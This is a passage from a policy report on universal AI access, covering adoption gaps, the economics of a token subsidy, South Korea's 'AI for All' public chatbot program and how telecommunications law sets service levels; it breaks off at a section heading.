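Survey estimates of how many people never use AI vary, probably because the questions differ. Verasight's *2026 Predictions Report* found that 22% of US adults never use AI tools of any kind. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that in November 2025, 38% never used AI for personal activities, down from 51% that April.

Microsoft has the broadest estimates for comparing countries. It uses data from its own products to estimate the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used generative AI in a given period. The table combines Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) with the second-quarter figures in IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). "North" and "South" are Microsoft's groups of mostly richer and mostly poorer countries.

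| Period | North | South | Difference | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 points | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 points | 1.75 |
| January–March 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 points | 1.79 |
| April–June 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 points | 1.78 |

Microsoft describes the gap as widening, which is true in percentage points. But use grew by about a quarter in both groups, so the ratio between them hardly changed.

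OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) describes the gap as closing because countries in Latin America, Africa and Oceania rose in its ranking of messages per person. A ranking is poor evidence for this, since one country can rise only if another falls, and the order doesn't show how far apart they are. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) makes a better argument, that the number of weekly users has grown fastest, in relative terms, in less developed countries since July 2023. But the gap could still have widened. If use rises from 1% to 4% of the population in one country and from 20% to 40% in another, it has grown faster in the first, yet the gap between them has grown from 19 to 36 percentage points.

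Use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, has become slightly more concentrated across countries. In its March Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) found that the 20 countries with the highest use per person accounted for 48% of the population-adjusted total, up from 45% in the previous report. Within the United States, the top five states' share fell from 30% to 24% between August 2025 and February 2026. Anthropic estimates that at this pace the states would reach roughly equal use in five to nine years, compared with its earlier estimate of two to five. Data on Claude are a narrower guide to AI use than data on ChatGPT, because at most about a tenth of American adults use Claude.

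### Frequent users and agent users

Having an account is a poor measure of how much someone gets from AI. Only 4% of American adults told Pew that they used chatbots almost constantly. OpenAI found that people who kept using ChatGPT sent 50% more messages a day after six months and had tried twice as many kinds of task. Some of that growth may come from improvements in ChatGPT rather than practice.

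Fewer people pay for AI. In *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (2026), 16.1% of 306 American participants had a paid AI subscription. The participants take online surveys for money, so the figure for the whole population could be quite different.

The gap in the amount of computing used is larger than the gap in the number of users. In June, Anthropic (2026) reported that 54% of sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, ran on Opus, the most capable class of model in the comparison, compared with 10% for ordinary chat and Cowork, its product for office tasks. Anthropic also matched work conversations to the occupations that normally do such work. Conversations matched to the best-paid third of occupations used 2.07 times as many tokens as those matched to the worst-paid third. Nearly all of the difference arose because users took 1.53 times as many turns and Claude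 wrote 1.34 times as much per turn. The occupations were grouped by their usual pay, which may differ from what the users themselves earned.

AI companies show how far agent use can go. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour worked by an employee. In *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), 59% of Anthropic staff said AI cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work. Part of that difference must come from the jobs, since Anthropic employs many programmers.

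Standard usage figures can miss this gap. OpenAI's (2026) consumer data for the first quarter leave out Codex, its coding agent. Two countries could have the same share of ChatGPT users while people in one of them run far more agents.

### Why people don't use AI

Pew asked people who don't use chatbots about five possible reasons, none of which was price. Sixty percent said lack of interest was a major reason, 54% worried about their personal information, 45% didn't trust the answers, and 29% didn't know how to use a chatbot. Only 3% feared that others would judge them.

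Verasight's *"I don't need it" is the top reason Americans skip AI* reports that only 5% of 517 non-users surveyed in the summer of 2025 gave cost as a main reason for not using AI, while 53% said they didn't need it and 38% didn't trust it. If non-users make up between 22% and 51% of adults, cost keeps between 1% and 3% of adults away. Ipsos' *Lack of need and lack of trust are still barriers for AI adoption* reports that the same two reasons come first when people explain why they don't use AI *more*, a question that also applies to existing users.

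These answers have limits. Someone who has never used an agent is unlikely to complain about its price, and "I don't need it" can mean "I don't need what the free version does". People also change their minds. Two-thirds of the non-users Pew surveyed said they were unlikely to start within a year, but non-use has been falling quickly.

Still, the survey answers suggest that a general allowance would be an expensive way to recruit new users. Suppose a program offers $5 of AI a month to 100 adults, 49 of whom already use chatbots. If those 49 accept, along with the 5% of non-users who blame the cost (about 2.6 people), the program spends about $258 a month, or roughly $100 for each new user. Even this estimate favors the subsidy, because those 2.6 people can already get a chatbot free.

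In Microsoft's figures for early 2026, about 66% of people in the South used the internet, against 90% in the North. Dividing AI use by internet use gives about 23% in the South and 31% in the North. This narrows the gap from 12 points to 7, so lack of internet access could account for a large part of it. The calculation doesn't establish cause, though, because Microsoft uses internet access to calculate its estimates, and people without a connection often lack money and schooling too. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* also lists electricity, data, skills, management and institutions as obstacles. It recommends cheap, task-specific "small AI" in local languages for developing economies.

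**Language.** On one standard test of general knowledge, GPT-3.5 answered about 50% of questions correctly in Japanese and 70% in English. By 2025, GPT-5 scored 87% in Japanese and 85% in English on a harder version. Microsoft thinks this improvement helped increase AI use in Japan, and it makes a similar argument about South Korea, where use rose after GPT-5's release. The timing fits, but popular new features such as image generation arrived in the same period and may also have contributed. Better models in a person's own language can make AI more useful without any change in price.

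South Korea would be hard to use as evidence that a subsidy works, because AI use there was already rising before the free national service opened. It went from about 26% in the first half of 2025 to 40.6% in the second quarter of 2026. If it keeps rising in 2027, the new service may have had little to do with it.

Anthropic found that people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation than newer users. When Anthropic adjusted for the task, model, country and type of use, the difference was still about 4 points. This could mean that people become more skilled by using AI, in which case late starters begin at a disadvantage. It could also mean that people who got poor results had already quit. The finding is also uncertain because Claude itself judged which conversations succeeded.

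**Income.** Anthropic reported in its January 2026 index that GDP per capita explains much of the difference in Claude use between countries. *What does Anthropic's Latest Economic Index Data Really tell us?*, a 2026 critique, disputes both that claim and a newspaper headline that presented it as a warning about inequality. Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that the price of AI causes the difference, because richer countries also have better connections, more schooling and more office jobs.

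Some gaps in access have causes that cheaper tokens would not change. OpenAI infers from first names that women now send most ChatGPT messages worldwide, but in Pakistan, Bangladesh and Mali its users are mostly men, even though women there are charged the same price as men.

### Is there a market failure?

To an economist, a market has failed if it leaves out people who value a service at more than it costs to provide. By that standard, the market for basic chat looks like a success. More than a billion people use ChatGPT, and text chats are free. The same capability also keeps getting cheaper. Stanford's AI Index for 2025 calculated that the price of using a model about as good as GPT-3.5 fell from $20 per million tokens in late 2022 to 7 cents two years later. Open-weight models, which trail the best closed ones by some months, make it hard for any company to charge much for last year's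 abilities.

Someone may still be too poor to buy the better service. That is a reason to redistribute income, possibly a good one, but it doesn't mean the market has failed.

Falling prices help less, however, when people need more tokens. In the two workloads used earlier in this report, an agent job on any of OpenAI's August models costs 800 times as much as a chat exchange on the same model. The price per token would have to fall 800-fold before the agent job cost what the exchange costs now. The decline that Stanford measured was only about a third of that factor. It also applied to a fixed level of ability, while the people and companies on the other side of a dispute may be paying for the newest model.

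Free users still face limits on files and images, and they also see advertisements, according to Airefs, a marketing company. Airefs also reports that growth in paid plans is concentrated in wealthier English-speaking countries, while most new users elsewhere choose the free tier or the $8 plan. This suggests that price limits what people buy after they start using AI.

Scarce computing capacity is a more serious problem, because large firms can outbid households for it. Vouchers would only partly solve it. Suppose providers can run 1,000 agent jobs a day and customers spend $16,000 a day on them, or $16 per job. If the government adds $1,600 a day in vouchers and everyone else keeps spending the same amount, the price rises to $17.60. Voucher holders get about 91 jobs, other customers get 91 fewer, and the providers collect the whole $1,600. Over several years the extra revenue may pay for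 more data centers, but in the meantime the subsidy only changes who gets the existing capacity. A government might want that, but it should expect to pay providers a higher price per job.

Vouchers would not close the gap in access to unreleased and partner-only models, because citizens cannot buy these models at any price.

### What happens when people are given AI

In the best-known early trial, Nicholas Otis and co-authors gave randomly chosen small-business owners in Kenya access to a GPT-4-based adviser through WhatsApp. They found no clear average effect on business performance. Owners who had been doing well tended to gain, while those who had been struggling did worse. The trial shows that equal access can produce unequal results, but it is a poor guide to the size of the benefit now because today's models are much better than GPT-4.

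Most of the newer trials are in education. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reviews such experiments, including one in which Franco and colleagues gave 572 students at the University of Nottingham a 15-minute lesson in Esperanto and about 20 minutes of practice. During practice, one group could only browse the web, another could use ChatGPT freely, and a third had ChatGPT and brief written advice on using it to learn. All of them then took an exam without help and were paid for good scores. Students who used ChatGPT freely scored an average of 0.04 standard deviations higher than the web group, roughly the difference between the 50th and 52nd percentiles. The group with advice scored 0.12 standard deviations lower than the web group, equivalent to the 45th percentile. Neither difference was statistically significant, and students with ChatGPT attempted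 fewer practice questions.

*Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) reports another experiment, in which people who studied on their own with AI did much better on exams than people who used traditional resources. But more people dropped out of the traditional group, apparently because they wanted the AI, and the analysis covers only those who finished. The two groups compared may therefore have differed in more than their use of AI, even though people were assigned to them at random.

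Neither study provides much evidence about a token floor. The Nottingham trial lasted less than an hour. Both studies measured exam results, while supporters of universal access mostly talk about jobs, small businesses and dealings with landlords or public offices. A more useful trial would give a paid plan to randomly chosen low-income adults for a year, leave others on the free tier, and compare the two groups' earnings, benefits received and disputes won. It should also report results separately for people who were already good at using AI.

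Time could be another limit. Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees at Anthropic would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. A person with two jobs and children may run out of attention for reading AI output long before they use up their tokens.

### Which gaps a token subsidy would close

| Gap | Current direction | Likely effect of a token subsidy |
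| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic chat among connected Americans | Closing by itself | Very small, since text chat is free |
| Older and younger Americans | Use is rising at every age, but the gap is still large | Small, unless older people's lack of interest is really about cost |
| US states | Closing slowly | Small |
| Richer and poorer countries | Wider in points, steady as a ratio | Small where people lack connections, larger where they have them but can't pay |
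| Skill in using AI | Unclear | Uncertain: more practice might help, but access alone may favor skilled users |
| Paid plans and agents | Probably widening | Could close part of it, at a cost that depends on the model |
| Unreleased and partner-only models | Depends on laboratories and governments | None |

Pew Research Center (2026) reports that AI use is rising at every age. It is less certain that the agent gap is widening, because that is inferred from rapid growth at AI companies and the number of tokens agents need, without a survey that tracks agent use by income.

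A subsidy has a better chance of closing the paid-plan gap than any other. It would do most for people who already use free AI, have a particular job for an agent, and can't pay for it. One agent job a week, of the size used earlier, would cost about $2.80 a month on GPT-5.6 Luna and $69 on Sol. If Luna can do the work, many of these people could probably afford it without help. If the work needs Sol, the subsidy would matter much more to them, but the government could afford to subsidize far fewer people.

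## What plans for universal AI access exist, and what does South Korea's provide?

Besides Frazier's token floor, plans for universal AI access include giving people a share of a company's computing power, buying subscriptions for a whole country, and building public models. South Korea is combining several of these approaches. Private companies will run the service, the state is lending them processors, and most of the models have to be Korean.

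### Allowances

To supply the monthly allowance, Frazier wants Congress to create an AI Access Fund and have the Treasury negotiate bulk purchases from certified AI companies. He suggests paying for it with a charge on the largest AI companies or with money from the existing Universal Service Fund.

Bulk buying is hard to combine with letting people spend the allowance at any certified company. Companies usually give discounts in return for a guaranteed volume, which the Treasury can't promise to any of them if people can switch every month. The Treasury could instead agree on prices in advance and pay only for what people use, but the discount would probably be smaller.

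It also matters whether the allowance is set in tokens or money. If everyone received a fixed number of tokens, they would have good reason to spend them on GPT-5.6 Sol, and at OpenAI's August prices the bill could be 25 times higher than if they all chose Luna. A fixed sum of money would cap the bill. Five dollars buys about 4.2 million output tokens from Luna or 167,000 from Sol, and users can decide which is worth more to them.

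In 2024, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested another kind of allowance, "universal basic compute". Everyone would get a share of the computing capacity behind a future model (his example was GPT-7) and could use it, sell it or give it away. The share would grow with the system, unlike a fixed allowance. If 100 million people split a trillion tokens a day equally, each would have 10,000, and if the capacity doubled, each would have 20,000 without a new government decision.

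The right to sell makes Altman's slice more like cash. Someone behind on the rent might sell hers to a company every month. That could well be her best use for it, but she would then have no AI to help her respond if her landlord's attorney wrote to her. Frazier thinks the idea is worth exploring, though he worries about relying on a single private supplier.

Alongside Altman's idea, Frazier mentions an auction system that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, proposed in a 2026 manifesto on "superintelligence". An ordinary auction would do little for universal access, because a company willing to pay $100 for an agent job would outbid a shop owner who could pay only $20. An auction could spread access more widely if everyone received the same number of bidding credits, or if the proceeds went to people who had been outbid.

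### Company offers and national subscriptions

In April 2026, OpenAI published industrial policy ideas that included a "right to AI". It compared expanding access to AI with earlier drives to spread literacy, electricity and the internet, and presented its ideas as a starting point for debate. OpenAI sells AI, so it would benefit if governments treated AI as a necessity, but the comparison may still be sound.

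Companies also give away access to win customers. In November 2025 OpenAI began offering people in India a free year of ChatGPT Go, its cheapest paid plan. Such offers can reach many people quickly and cost the government nothing, but the company decides when they end.

Some governments have negotiated with a vendor themselves:

- Malta announced an agreement with OpenAI in 2026 under which citizens who complete a course on using AI get ChatGPT Plus free for a year.
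- Estonia's AI Leap program, which began in September 2025, planned to give about 20,000 upper-secondary students and 3,000 teachers access to AI tools, including an educational version of ChatGPT, in its first year.
- In Britain, the Guardian reported in August 2025 that Altman and the technology secretary had discussed ChatGPT Plus for the whole country, at a cost of up to £2 billion. Nothing came of it.

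OpenAI announced that the United Arab Emirates would "enable ChatGPT nationwide". Reports in 2025 that every resident would get ChatGPT Plus free went well beyond that announcement.

The £2 billion estimate for Britain works out at £29 for each of its roughly 69 million people, while a year of ChatGPT Plus cost about £240. Either OpenAI would have given a discount of nearly 90%, or the estimate was based on only about one person in eight signing up. National subscriptions are quick to arrange because the service already exists. But they tie a country to one supplier, and when a one-year deal expires, people must pay or lose the service.

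### Public and cooperative AI

Switzerland has taken a different approach with Apertus, an open-weight model that two federal universities and the national supercomputing center released in September 2025. They also published details of its training data and methods. The Public AI Inference Utility, a non-profit project, gives access to people who can't run the model themselves. The larger version of Apertus has 70 billion parameters, about a tenth as many as the biggest model in the South Korean project.

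Cooperatives are rarer. READ-COOP, a European cooperative founded in 2019, runs Transkribus, which uses AI to read handwritten historical documents. Many of its members are archives, libraries and universities. Transkribus shows that users can own an AI service together, at least when they share a specialized need that large companies have neglected. American farmers were in roughly the same position with electricity in 1935. People who want a general chatbot are in a different position because several companies are competing to provide one.

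### Why South Korea calls access a right

South Korea's AI for All is much larger than any of these public projects. On 13 July 2026 the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, announced that a free chatbot based on Korean models would launch within the year. He said people should learn AI as they learn arithmetic and Hangul, the Korean alphabet (정, 2026, *연내 무료 국산 AI 챗봇 나온다…'모두의 AI' 사업 착수*).

A week later Kim Yong-beom, the president's chief of staff for policy, called access to AI "a basic right" (Bahk, 2026, *AI access is now basic right, presidential policy aide says*). He argued that AI increasingly determines people's chances in education and work, so the state must make sure nobody is left out. He distinguished this from welfare, saying, "If cash helps people consume, computing helps them produce."

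That contrast is overstated, because people can also spend cash on computing, tools or training. A stronger reason to provide AI directly is that people who have never used an AI agent can't easily judge what one would be worth to them.

Kim also wants the state's role to be temporary. *靑 김용범 “모두의 AI로 인공지능 주권 확보…시장 돌면 정부는 퇴장”* (최, 2026) describes a plan in which the government takes on the early risk and withdraws once the market can sustain itself. This is hard to reconcile with a basic right, which people should keep whether or not the market is healthy. The ministry's answer is to require companies to keep essential functions free even after the state-funded computing runs out, while letting them charge for premium features and specialized services. This requirement resembles a universal service obligation, although it applies only to companies that chose to join.

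The government also has motives other than access. President Lee Jae-myung told the cabinet on 1 December that South Korea was developing public AI to protect national security and prevent leaks of national data. "Our data should be managed by us, utilised by us," he said, according to AsiaOne's *South Korea to introduce public AI service on Dec 15, minister says* (2026). Pranab Baruah, a policy analyst quoted by Han (2026) in *Can AI be a public utility?*, calls the project "essentially an industrial policy". That seems to describe its rules accurately, since they direct a great deal of demand to Korean model developers. The government may still be sincere about access, but widening access and supporting Korean developers conflict whenever a foreign model would serve people better.

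### Who will run it

On 28 August, the ministry chose three of the six groups that applied, led by the telephone companies SK Telecom and KT and by Kakao, which owns the messenger KakaoTalk. According to *전 국민 'AI 사다리' 놓였다…의미와 남은 과제는* (김, 2026), the applicants' presentations could earn up to 50 points for accessibility and plans to win users, 30 for quality, stability and security, and 20 for contributions to the Korean AI industry. A separate written round examined the models and the plans for using processors. The scoring favored companies that already had millions of customers.

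Naver, the country's largest mobile platform operator, did not take part. It was reportedly worried about the tight timetable and having to use other companies' models (Nam, 2026, *SKT, KT, Kakao consortiums selected for free AI service for public*). It already offers free AI on its own platforms.

On 2 December the ministry confirmed that all three services would open on 15 December under a shared brand. *SKT는 전화, 카카오는 카톡, KT는 TV…'모두의 AI' 15일 출시* (김, 2026) gives their names.

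| Leader | Service | Main models | Main ways to use it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SK Telecom | A-dot All | Its own A.X K2, plus models from Upstage, Motif and LG | App, phone calls and text messages |
| KT | Ieum Cube | Its own Mi:dm, plus models from Upstage and Motif | App, the web portal Daum, television and partners' sites |
| Kakao | Toktok Baksa ("Dr. Toktok") | Its own Kanana, plus models from LG | KakaoTalk |

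The channels are probably the most promising part of the design. SK Telecom's customers will be able to call or text a number without installing anything, which should help older people who find apps difficult. Kakao will put its service in a messenger that people already use, and its partner LG Uplus plans a simple telephone version this year. A familiar telephone call should help people who don't know how to use a chatbot more than an allowance would, but it does less for people who distrust AI or have no interest in it.

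### What the agents will do

The launch will center on general chatbots, and agents will follow in stages. 안 and 정 (2026) report in *'모두의 AI' 본게임 시작…SKT·KT·카카오, 생활형 AI로 승부수* that SK Telecom is connecting its service to the government's online portal and an identity-checking app so that people can get 83 kinds of official certificate, such as proof of residence. SK Telecom also plans for the service to explain users' medical records, book appointments, and call shops or public offices for them.

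KT plans to tell people about public benefits they could claim. Its partners include a property site, a fashion retailer and a price-comparison service, so a user could search them all in one conversation. Kakao wants to handle searches, applications, bookings and payments inside KakaoTalk, and to let outside developers offer their own agents there. The National IT Industry Promotion Agency (NIPA), which runs the program with the ministry, plans to add train booking in 2027, as 최 and 윤 (2026) report in *전화·포털·카톡 ‘AI비서’ 3사 승부… 개인정보·안전성 관건*.

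The government is building its own services to connect to these. Two ministries and 27 public bodies plan 46 services, 31 in 2026 and 15 in 2027, according to 김 (2026), in *李대통령 "모두의 AI 무료 제공 반대"…데이터 배당 제안*. Examples include tax advice, patent searches and health management. These links could be more useful to many users than a slightly better chatbot, because a foreign company can explain how to apply for a benefit but can't submit the application unless the government gives it access.

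Bae told the cabinet that the complete version might not arrive until the end of 2027, according to *대국민 AI 서비스 '모두의 AI' 15일 출시…'유료 버전의 90% 성능 도달'* (송, 2026). The companies have had little time to test with the public. The ministry planned a trial version for the end of September, as Asia Business Daily's *Six Companies, Including SKT, KT, and Kakao* reported, but later moved it to October. Two weeks before the launch, the trial was still limited to people involved in the services.

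### How Korean the models must be

According to Han, at least 50% of each service's model use must come from qualifying Korean-developed models, and at least another 30% from models made by other Korean companies. That would leave no more than 20% for foreign models. 김's August article is less precise and could also mean that the 30% counts toward the 50%, which would leave up to half for foreign models. Han's reading fits the rest of the policy better, because the ministry allows foreign models only for functions that Korean technology can't perform adequately. All the models the three groups named in August are Korean.

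The effect of a quota also depends on what the ministry counts. In the workloads used earlier in this report, a chat exchange takes 1,500 tokens and an agent job takes 2.2 million. If the quota counts requests, a company could send its hardest 20% of requests to a foreign model and stay within the rules, even if those requests used most of its tokens. If the quota counts tokens, one agent job on a foreign model would count as much as about 1,470 chat exchanges.

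The 30% rule stops each leader from using only its own model and gives smaller developers such as Upstage and Motif guaranteed customers. It also gives a company a reason to send some questions to a rival's model even when its own would answer them better. Naver's reluctance suggests that this is a real drawback for the operators.

### How far 512 processors go

The government is lending the three groups 512 of Nvidia's B200 processors in 2026. The first-ranked group gets 256 and the others 128 each, but the ministry has not published the ranking. South Korea has about 52 million residents, so the loan amounts to roughly one processor for every 100,000 people.

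One processor can serve many people at once, because few of them are waiting for an answer at any given moment. Suppose each B200 generates 2,000 tokens a second across all its users. This figure is invented, and the true speed could be several times higher or lower depending on the model and how long users will wait. The 512 processors would then generate about 88 billion tokens a day. The table divides that among everyone in the country, among the roughly 23 million Koreans who used generative AI in 2025, and among 10 million users, the project's minimum monthly target according to *SKT·카카오·KT, '모두의 AI' 개발 시동…1000만 MAU 목표* (박, 2026). As before, a chat exchange uses 500 output tokens and an agent job uses 200,000.

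| Users | People per processor | Chat exchanges per person per day | Or one agent job per person every |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 52 million | 101,600 | 3.4 | 118 days |
| 23 million | 44,900 | 7.7 | 52 days |
| 10 million | 19,500 | 17.7 | 23 days |

These figures assume that the processors are busy day and night, but use drops when people sleep. If a tenth of the day's use falls in the busiest hour, the system can handle only about 42% of that daily total without making people wait. With 10 million users, that is about seven exchanges per person per day. This is probably enough for ordinary chat, since many monthly users won't use the service every day. Models that reason at length before answering would use up the capacity faster.

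Even at the project's minimum target, the state's processors could run only about one agent job per user every three weeks. This estimate is generous because it ignores the processing needed for each job's two million input tokens.

So "unlimited" can only mean that nobody has a personal quota. When demand exceeds capacity, the companies will have to make people wait, switch them to smaller models, or restrict what the agents do. Light users might prefer a quota, since without one a few people running agents all day could slow the service for everyone.

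Splitting the processors between the groups makes this harder. Kakao hopes for 5 million monthly users by December and 10 million by the end of 2027, according to *Korea to provide free AI agents for all citizens through messenger, texts* (Nam, 2026). If Kakao ranked second or third, it has 128 processors, or about one for every 39,000 users at its December target. SK Telecom's main model has 688 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, each copy needs at least four B200s, so SK Telecom could run at most 64 copies if it ranked first and 32 if it did not.

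The 512 processors are what the state is providing this year. The service could use more, because the companies can add their own hardware and several of their partners make Korean AI chips. From 2027 the state will also help with running costs. Han describes this as covering nationwide operating costs, while Nam's August report says the government will pay part of them. When the ministry chose the operators, it had not published how much it would pay or how.

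### Is it better than what people have?

The government originally justified its plan by pointing to the limits on free services. By the ministry's count, 21 million of the 23 million Koreans who used generative AI were on free versions of foreign products such as ChatGPT and Gemini, which restricted daily use. That argument has weakened since OpenAI removed its limit on free text chats in August. A free Korean chatbot now has to offer better answers, or agents that people would otherwise pay for.

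Bae says it does. He told the cabinet that the developers had first aimed to match free foreign services and had now reached about 90% of the performance of paid ones. News reports of the meeting cited no test for this figure. The gap could matter more than it sounds. If a paid model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, a model with 90% of its score answers 81 correctly and makes 19 mistakes instead of 10.

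Kim Dong-hwan, who runs the Korean AI company 42Maru, said in August that, judging by benchmarks and user tests, South Korea's models were not yet good enough to compete with foreign ones. He spoke more than three months before the launch, and the models have presumably improved since. Users can compare the services themselves from 15 December, which will provide better evidence than either man's estimate.

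Reaching the target of 10 million monthly users would not show whether the project widened access, because all of them could come from the 23 million Koreans who already use AI. Putting a chatbot inside KakaoTalk could also add many monthly users who try it only once. Better measures would be how many users had never used AI before, and how many people received a benefit or certificate that they would otherwise have gone without.

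### Privacy

Lee mostly worries that data might leave the country, but access by the operators and the state may concern users just as much. SK Telecom's health service would read a person's test results and prescriptions. KT plans a memory feature that, with the user's consent, would record interests, schedules and unfinished tasks. The government also plans a service to detect children and teenagers in crisis, which could protect some of them but would also mean examining sensitive information about many others.

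An agent that can pay bills and file applications can do more damage than a chatbot if it makes a mistake or someone takes control of it. In late November, NIPA was still discussing privacy protection and safeguards with the three groups. The ministry has a team looking for weaknesses before the launch and is setting up another to handle complaints and suggestions. Given these risks, introducing agents gradually is sensible, even though it delays the most useful features.

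### Free, or paid and refunded?

Two weeks before the launch, President Lee objected to making the service free. When Bae said its main advantage was that it cost nothing, Lee replied that people treat free things as having little value. He asked for a way to charge without burdening anyone, perhaps by refunding the fee in local currency (a kind of voucher for local shops), as 최 (2026) reports in *李 “무료 반대”…15일 첫선 '모두의 AI' 구독료, 지역화폐로 환급될까*.

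Lee also suggested giving people coupons for AI and letting them choose the company. He argued that a company has no reason to try hard if its support is guaranteed, but does if it earns more by attracting users. The coupons would be similar to Frazier's allowance, except that people could spend them only on the Korean services. They would reward quality if users compared the three services, but Kakao might collect many of them just because its service is already in the messenger people have open.

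He also proposed a "data dividend", which would pay people for sharing records of how they use the service. Bae suggested paying in points. The idea is that these records help improve the models, so the people who supply them deserve a share. But a reward that rises with use would encourage pointless conversations, which make poor training data and take up scarce processors. It would also put the most pressure on poorer people to give up their privacy, since they need the money most.

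Even a fully refunded fee would be harder on people with little money than a free service, because they would have to pay first. In the Kenyan electricity trial, many more households said they would buy a connection when they didn't have to find the money within six weeks. The ministry's July rule that essential functions must stay free would prevent this problem, but the president has now asked officials to find an alternative to the rule.

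## Who would set the level of AI service, and how?

To guarantee AI access, somebody has to set a service level, meaning how good the AI must be and how much of it each person gets. South Korea's promise of "unlimited" use settles neither question. Telecommunications regulators have set service levels for decades, mostly by looking at what the majority of customers already buy.

### What telecommunications law guarantees

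In the United States, Congress let the level evolve. When the FCC decides which services to support, section 254(c)(1) of the U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications* requires it to consider whether each one:

- is essential to education, public health or public safety
- already has "a substantial majority of residential customers" as subscribers, through their own choices in the market
- is something that carriers are deploying in public networks
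- is consistent with the public interest.

The Supreme Court treated such criteria as requirements in its 2025 ruling. The subscription test is the hardest to get around because it depends on a count of subscribers, while officials can argue that almost any useful service is essential or in the public interest. The FCC's first list, in 1997, consisted of services most households already had, such as a line they didn't share with neighbors, touch-tone dialing and access to emergency services.

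The FCC gets advice on the list from a Federal-State Joint Board, made up of three FCC commissioners, four state utility commissioners and a consumer advocate. In 1996 Congress gave the board nine months to make its first recommendations and the FCC another six to act on them. The FCC has a year to act on later recommendations.

For broadband, the FCC has also set a speed benchmark, which it uses to report on whether adequate service is reaching all Americans.

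| Year adopted | Download speed (Mbps) | Upload speed (Mbps) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1999 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2010 | 4 | 1 |
| 2015 | 25 | 3 |
| 2024 | 100 | 20 |

The benchmark does not automatically apply to the lines that the Universal Service Fund pays for. In December 2014 the FCC required large phone companies to provide 10 Mbps download and 1 Mbps upload speeds in return for rural subsidies. Seven weeks later it raised the benchmark to 25 and 3, so a company could build what it had promised and still fall short of the FCC's definition of broadband. Requirements also vary by place. In Alaska, the goal for subsidized mobile service is 35 Mbps down and 3 up in some areas and 5 and 1 in others (Federal Register, 2025).

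The European Union's 2018 telecommunications code lists eleven uses that an adequate internet connection must support, including email, job searching, internet banking, dealing with government and video calls of standard quality. Each country then chooses a speed that can support them, taking into account the minimum speed that most of its consumers already have.

Britain's rules set a minimum broadband speed. Since March 2020, people who can't get an affordable connection of 10 Mbit/s down and 1 Mbit/s up have been able to request one, though they may have to pay part of the cost if it exceeds £3,400. The rules also cover data allowances and how many customers may share capacity, because a line that reaches 10 Mbit/s early in the morning can be unusable in the evening. By law, the government must order a review of the minimum speed once 75% of premises subscribe to at least 30 Mbit/s.

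All three systems therefore follow the majority, which is reasonable. Phone customers pay for the American fund, and many of them are not rich. They shouldn't have to buy other people a service that most households have decided they can do without. Waiting also protects the public from paying for a technology that turns out to be a fad. The FCC has sometimes moved faster by attaching conditions to its money. In 2011 it claimed "clear authority" to do this and required companies that received support for telephone service to offer broadband too.

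An AI guarantee needs some other way to set its level, because the subscription test would exclude the service that people are most likely to need help paying for. About half of American adults used chatbots in early 2026, so basic chat might pass the test in a year or two, but it is already free. Paid plans and agents would fail for much longer. By the time a substantial majority had them, the tenants and small businesses in Frazier's argument would have spent years facing better-equipped opponents.

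### A minimum test score

The law could require any subsidized model to reach a certain score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions or tasks. The AI testing company Artificial Analysis combines nine benchmarks of office work, coding, science and general knowledge into its Intelligence Index. Meta's small model, Muse Ember, scored 36 and cost 14 cents per index task, according to *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Meta's larger Muse Wonder scored 44 but cost $6.95 per task, about 50 times as much.

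The table applies these costs to a hypothetical program that gives 10 million people 20 such tasks a month. The GPT-6.1 Sol figures come from the index's October update (Artificial Analysis, 2026), and the Fable figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. Most index tasks are much longer than a chat exchange.

| Model | Score | Cost per task | Program cost per year | Whole tasks that $5 buys |
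| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Muse Ember | 36 | $0.14 | $336 million | 35 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 36 | $0.41 | $984 million | 12 |
| Muse Wonder | 44 | $6.95 | $16.7 billion | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 55 | $1.27 | $3.0 billion | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | $26.54 | $63.7 billion | 0 |

The budget depends on the score the law requires and on whether the buyer must look for the cheapest model that meets it. If Meta were the only supplier, raising the floor from 36 to 44 would add more than $16 billion a year. But Sol scores higher than Wonder and costs less than a fifth as much. A program that could buy any model above the floor would pay about nine times the cost of Ember, still a big increase for eight points.

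A single score can hide differences that matter to users. Ember and Haiku both scored 36, but on a test of factual knowledge Ember answered 21.1% of questions correctly and Haiku 34.7%. Ember declined to answer 64% of the questions, and its rate of made-up answers was half Haiku's. Someone asking about a benefit deadline might well prefer the model that more often declines to answer instead of making something up.

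Companies can also choose flattering test conditions. Most models have an effort setting, which controls how much reasoning they do before answering. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 at maximum effort and 35 at low effort, which cost a tenth as much. A provider could qualify at the high setting and serve the public at the low one, unless someone tested the service people were getting.

Developers could also train on the test questions. Artificial Analysis now bases 60% of the index on private questions or answers, which makes this harder. But if a public program used private tests, a company that failed one could not check whether the questions were fair.

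A score requirement would also be hard to keep up to date. In early September, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the open-weight model GLM-5.3 a score of 60. By late October, the same model at the same setting scored 32 because the index had switched to harder tests. If a law had required a score of 50, the model would have qualified in September but not in October. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* already lists 14 retired tests and nine in use. Using a fixed version of the index would avoid these jumps, but eventually every model would pass.

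### A maximum distance behind the best model

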